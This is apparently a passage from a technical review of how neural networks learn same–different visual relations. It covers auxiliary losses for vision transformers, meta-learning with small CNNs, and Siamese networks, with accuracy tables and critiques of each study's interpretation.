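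*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped internal states between images to change which of two colored squares the model treated as being on the left. Swapping the squares' patches together with the surrounding background changed the model's answer immediately, and they conclude that background patches also carry information about the order. The CLIP ViT also sends most of its attention to the background after layer 6. Interventions confined to the objects' patches, like those in the same–different experiments, could therefore miss a judgment that the network has already moved to other patches.

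## Changing the training to see whether the shortcut goes away

Interventions on a finished network can locate a comparison, but they don't explain why training did or didn't produce one. To find out, researchers keep the architecture the same and change the training or the input. If the network then generalizes, the architecture could already represent a general rule, and the earlier failure came from whatever they changed. If it still fails, the result shows little, because another change might have worked.

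*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies transformers that process sequences of symbols. The network should find an earlier copy of a trigger symbol and use what came after it, but in the training sequences, a rule based only on position is also always right. The paper proves that if the training data are varied enough, the network learns to match symbols and avoids the positional shortcut. The required variety grows with the number of possible trigger symbols.

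Training on another kind of data can help too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to retrieve information about objects described in text, then continued training it only on images. Its average accuracy on unfamiliar text problems rose substantially, to 69.5%. In the same–different task, Tartaglini and colleagues made a CLIP ViT rely more on shape by training it on masked shapes. Tong and Pehlevan reduced the number of training symbols a network needed for the same task by making its learning richer.

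### Extra losses for a vision transformer

Lepori and colleagues tried to fix ViTs that started from random weights. They again trained the networks on only 32 of their 256 objects, then tested them on new images of those objects and on new combinations of the same shapes and colors.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that normally measures how wrong the network's answers are. Lepori and colleagues added two terms to the loss, based on what they had found inside the CLIP ViT.

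- The disentanglement loss uses probes at layer 3. One tries to identify an object's shape from half of the numbers in a patch's state, and another tries to identify its color from the other half. Ordinary probes leave the network alone, but the errors of these probes also change the ViT's weights, which pushes it to store shape and color separately.
- The pipeline loss acts on attention. It rewards attention within each object in layers 3 to 5 and attention between the two objects in layers 6 and 7. It applies to a fixed random selection of four, six or eight heads in each layer. It doesn't dictate the exact pattern, so a patch could satisfy the within-object part by attending only to itself.

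| Added loss | Training images | New images, familiar objects | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Pipeline, within-object part only | 91.6% | 88.8% | 84.5% |
| Pipeline, between-object part only | 93.0% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Pipeline, both parts | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Either loss removes most of the errors on familiar objects, so the architecture can represent a much better solution than ordinary training found. But with ordinary training, the ViT did about equally badly everywhere, even on its training images, so it didn't have a shortcut in the usual sense, and the losses mostly fixed a failure to learn.

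They also supplied information that the labels "same" and "different" don't contain. The disentanglement loss needs the shape and color of every object, and the pipeline loss needs the patches each object occupies. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a ViT could learn this information from the same–different labels alone.

Accuracy on new combinations was 8.5 points lower than on familiar objects with the disentanglement loss, but only 1.6 points lower with the full pipeline loss. This may be because each color appeared with only two shapes on average in training, which made color a strong clue to shape. The half of the state meant for shape could therefore have stored some color information, which would be misleading for new combinations. Lepori and colleagues did not test this explanation.

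The scores are also consistent with a new shortcut. A network that compared only colors would score about 97% on new combinations, more than any network in the table. The ordinary ViT had not learned even that rule, but a ViT with an added loss might have learned a rough version of it. The disentanglement loss encourages the network to store shape information at layer 3, but later layers may not use it. Training a probe to read shape from layer 3 wouldn't show whether they do, because the loss itself trains the network to make such probes succeed. Swapping shapes inside the network would be a better test, but Lepori and colleagues report no such interventions on these ViTs.

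### Two losses for the four-object task

For the four-object task, the pipeline loss also rewards attention between the two pairs in layers 8 and 9.

| Added loss | Training images | New images, familiar objects | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Disentanglement | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Pipeline | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Neither loss was enough by itself. With only the pipeline loss, the ViT got 66.1% of its training images right but stayed at chance on new ones, so it had probably memorized some of the training images.

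The drop to 77.4% on new combinations looks severe, but some of it comes from having two pairs to judge. If the network judges each pair correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent and it compares the two judgments perfectly, then

P(correct) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

because two wrong judgments cancel out. A score of 77.4% then corresponds to about 87% accuracy per pair, which is within the range that the two-object ViTs reached on new combinations with one added loss. Errors on single pairs don't explain the ordinary ViT's failure, however. It judged single pairs with 76.5% accuracy in the two-object task, which would give 64% here, but it scored 50.1%.

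Lepori and colleagues also trained networks with different combinations of the parts of the pipeline loss. Removing either the disentanglement loss or the part that rewards attention between the objects of a pair reduced accuracy on familiar objects to chance. Removing the part that rewards attention within objects left accuracy at 87.7%, compared with 91.4% for the full set. The main results list 94.1% for the full set, so differences of a few points mean little. Rewarding attention within objects is therefore not essential when the disentanglement loss is used, perhaps because that loss already requires every patch of an object to carry information about the whole object.

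Lepori and colleagues conclude that a network can fail either in describing the objects or in comparing them, and that fixing only one of these may not be enough. Pretraining seems to help with both. A CLIP ViT fine-tuned on the same 32 objects without either loss scored 98.3% on new combinations in the four-object task.

### Meta-learning

Gupta and colleagues changed the training algorithm but kept the architecture and the images the same. They used small CNNs without pretraining, based on designs from Kim and colleagues, and trained them on images from SVRT problem 1 and the nine sets that Puebla and Bowers made. They treated each of the ten kinds of image as a separate task, although the rule for "same" is identical in all ten.

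Their algorithm, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), looks for starting weights from which a little further training works well. It proceeds in episodes:

1. Choose one of the ten tasks. Draw a support set of 4, 6, 8 or 10 labeled images, half of them "same", and a query set of three other images.
2. Copy the network, whose weights are θ, and train the copy briefly on the support set. One step gives it the weights φ = θ − α∇*L*ₛ(θ), where *L*ₛ is the loss on the support set, ∇*L*ₛ is its gradient, and α is 0.01.
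3. Measure the copy's loss on the query set, *L*_q(φ).
4. Adjust the original weights θ to make that loss smaller, then draw the next episode.

Gupta and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per task. For a small step α, the quantity that MAML reduces is approximately

*L*_q(φ) ≈ *L*_q(θ) − α ∇*L*_q(θ) · ∇*L*ₛ(θ).

Reducing the first term is ordinary training on the query images. The second term favors weights where a step that helps on the support images also helps on the query images. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this encourages abstraction, because the angles of particular shapes are unlikely to help with other images, while information about sameness helps with all of them.

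This explanation is incomplete. The support and query images in an episode always come from the same task, so a feature that works only for filled shapes, for example, helps with both. The pressure to find features that work across drawing styles comes from using one set of starting weights for all ten tasks, but ordinary training on the combined images also requires one set of weights to handle all ten.

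For comparison, Gupta and colleagues pooled all the support and query images and trained the same CNNs on them in the ordinary way. These networks stayed near chance on most tasks, but the two-layer CNN reached 99% on the scrambled set and 80% on the lines set. Gupta and colleagues suggest that shallow networks pick up the straight, right-angled lines in these sets. The scrambled set also has a simpler shortcut, because only its "different" images contain a broken-up polygon. A network can classify the images by detecting one, without comparing anything.

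With MAML, the six-layer CNN succeeded consistently across runs, but the two-layer CNN still performed at chance on most tasks. The improvement therefore depended on both the algorithm and the network's depth.

Both conditions used the same images, but the learning rate was 0.001 for ordinary training and 0.0001 for MAML's updates to the starting weights. Kim and colleagues had also used 0.0001. Ordinary training at the lower rate would show whether the learning rate contributed to the difference in results. The amount of data may also matter. If the four support sizes were equally common, there were about 100,000 images in total, whereas Messina and colleagues gave their much deeper CNNs 400,000 for a single SVRT problem.

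### How far this answers the earlier verdict

The six-layer CNN might have learned a separate trick for each of the ten kinds of image. To check this, Gupta and colleagues trained it on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each kind in turn. Its accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven of them. It was lower on arrows and scrambled shapes, and lowest on lines, though still consistently above chance.

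A small CNN with no pretraining and no special mechanism for relations can evidently learn a rule that carries over to several unfamiliar drawing styles. This contradicts the broad conclusion of Puebla and Bowers and the earlier claim by Kim and colleagues that feedforward networks have a "fundamental inability" to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly.

The seven successes are less varied than they seem, though. Six of the sets contain polygons made by nearly the same program, each with a small change such as thicker lines, a random color or a solid fill. Whenever Gupta and colleagues held out one of these sets, the other five remained in training. The seventh success was on the original SVRT curves.

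The three difficult sets are the ones whose "different" pairs contain near matches. They include the lines and arrows that were hardest for Puebla and Bowers's broadly trained networks. MAML improved on those results but did not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues did not test the rectangles, straight lines, connected squares or connected circles.

The two studies are also hard to compare directly because Gupta and colleagues report accuracy instead of AUC. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, 95% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99, while an "excellent" AUC of 0.8 corresponds to only 72% accuracy. The meta-trained CNN may therefore be considerably better than the earlier networks, even on sets where they seemed to do well.

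Another difference could make the new test easier. A MAML network normally trains on an episode's labeled support images before it answers. Gupta and colleagues do not make clear whether it did this when tested on the held-out kind of image. If it did, it had up to ten labeled examples of the new drawing style, while the networks of Puebla and Bowers had none. A few examples could correct a badly placed cutoff between "same" and "different", or adapt the network's features to the new style. Testing the network with its starting weights, before it trains on these examples, would show how much of the rule it had already learned.

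### Giving each object its own channel

Researchers can also change the input so that the network never has to separate the objects. Twin (or Siamese) networks do this by giving each object its own copy of a CNN. Two studies of these networks tested different things, though their results seem to disagree.

| | Kim and colleagues | Puebla and Bowers |
|---|---|---|
| Network | small CNN | ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 |
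| Output of each copy | a map of features at each position | each feature averaged over all positions |
| Training images | PSVRT patterns | irregular polygons |
| Measure | ease of learning at different image sizes | AUC on other drawing styles |
| Result | easy at every size | poor on lines and scrambled shapes |

Kim and colleagues split each PSVRT image by hand into two images with one item each. Each item kept its original position, so positions varied as much as before. The twin network learned the task within 5 million images at every image size, whereas most runs of the ordinary CNN had failed on large images even after 20 million. In informal tests, twin networks with a single convolutional layer also learned much faster than the ordinary CNN.

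A likely reason is that each channel of the twin network contains only one item, so the network can combine features from all positions and still have a description of that item, without using its location. In a shared image, this would mix the two items together, so an ordinary CNN needs position information to tell them apart.

This result identifies one source of difficulty, but it doesn't show which properties the twin network compared. Kim and colleagues measured how easily the network learned, using only the kind of image it was training on. Separate channels would also make it easier to compare only the items' pixel totals.

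Puebla and Bowers therefore tested whether twin networks generalize. After training on irregular polygons, their networks had an AUC above 0.9 on new ones. Both versions were only "acceptable" on arrows, with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8, and poor on lines and scrambled shapes. The ResNet-152 version was also poor on shapes with a random line color. Each object had its own image, so difficulty in separating the objects can't explain these failures.

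The averaging step may be part of the cause, because it discards the positions of features. In the lines and scrambled sets, the "different" objects have similar parts in different places, so their averages could be nearly the same. The training images are another possible cause, since two unrelated polygons seldom differ only in the arrangement of their parts.

After training on all ten kinds of image, the twin networks did better than ordinary ones on connected squares, even though only the ordinary networks had also trained on judging position. Separation therefore seems to have helped without that extra task.

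Giving the network each object as a separate input means it doesn't have to separate them itself, but it still has to encode the properties that matter. The twin network of Kellman and colleagues also had separate inputs but still generalized poorly.

More recent models are designed to find the objects themselves. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests one such model on same–different problems after withholding 50, 85 or 95 objects from training. Withholding objects is a good way to detect memorization, but it can't rule out every shortcut, because ESBN passed tests on new shapes by checking whether two centered images were identical.

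### What the retrained networks compute

Gupta and colleagues did not examine the inside of their meta-trained CNNs, so the rule these networks learned remains unknown. The networks' errors on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes could come from a coarse comparison that misses how parts are arranged, or from a precise comparison that depends on features found mainly in polygons. Editing one part of a shape at a time could help distinguish these possibilities.

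*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) studied networks trained with MAML by adapting copies of the same starting weights, each to a different function, and comparing the resulting weights. In the MAML networks, the differences between these weights reflected the structure of the set of functions more reliably than in networks that had learned to adapt quickly through ordinary pretraining.

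For the same–different CNNs, this method would mostly show how the weights adapt to different drawing styles, because all ten tasks have the same rule. Adding tasks with other rules, such as counting mirror images as "same", would make the adapted weights show more about the comparison itself. Interchange interventions could then test whether the adapted networks use the properties each rule requires.
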